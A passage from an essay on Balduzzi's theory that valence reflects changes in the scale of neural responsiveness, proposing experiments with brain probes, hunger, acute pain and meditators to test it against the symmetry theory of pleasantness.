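Balduzzi proposes estimating changes in scale from the size of the brain's responses to probes. Researchers could use flashes, sounds or magnetic pulses, or measure the pupil as a sign of how strongly neurons respond. If the average response shrinks from 10 to 9 microvolts over ten seconds, its natural log falls by about 0.105, or roughly 0.01 per second. This estimates the total change in scale, and to find the part that counts as valence, researchers would also have to block or activate a bodily signal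 and see how the responses changed.

The perturbational complexity index also uses magnetic pulses, but it would be a poor substitute because it is closer to a measure of shape. Differential entropy comes closer to measuring scale, since halving a signal's amplitude lowers it by 0.69 in natural units, as much as λ falls when the gain halves. But muscle activity and wakefulness also affect differential entropy, so probes would be a better test.

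Measurement is slow in practice, because each estimate averages many responses and researchers need at least two to calculate a rate. A sharp pain could be over before the first estimate was finished, and the probes themselves might be unpleasant. Hunger would be easier to study because it changes slowly. Researchers could give volunteers either a hormone that causes hunger or a placebo, record responses to quiet sounds, and ask for valence and arousal ratings every few minutes. Balduzzi's theory predicts that the responses should shrink while hunger is growing, and that the bad feeling should fade once the hunger signal levels off, even if the person still wants food.

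Acute pain might give a different result, because people often become more alert when they hurt themselves, which could make their responses larger. Balduzzi says that his model describes the later stage of rest and recovery, and that much of the early arousal belongs to a separate defensive reaction. He also distinguishes arousal from the breadth of responsiveness. But if responses consistently grew during the first seconds of a severe burn, he would have to show that the part due to pain signals was shrinking.

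Meditators who can stay in a blissful jhana for ten minutes could help test Balduzzi's theory against the symmetry theory. If pleasantness consists in symmetry, a steady, symmetrical state can be blissful for as long as it lasts. On Balduzzi's theory, the bliss would continue only while signals from the body kept raising responsiveness. An increase of 1% per second would raise it about 400-fold in ten minutes, unless some process the meditators didn't feel lowered it again. If they reported constant bliss while both their bodily signals and their brain responses stayed level, that would be strong evidence against his theory. The result would be compatible with the symmetry theory, but its proponents would still need to show that the meditators' brain harmonics were unusually consonant.
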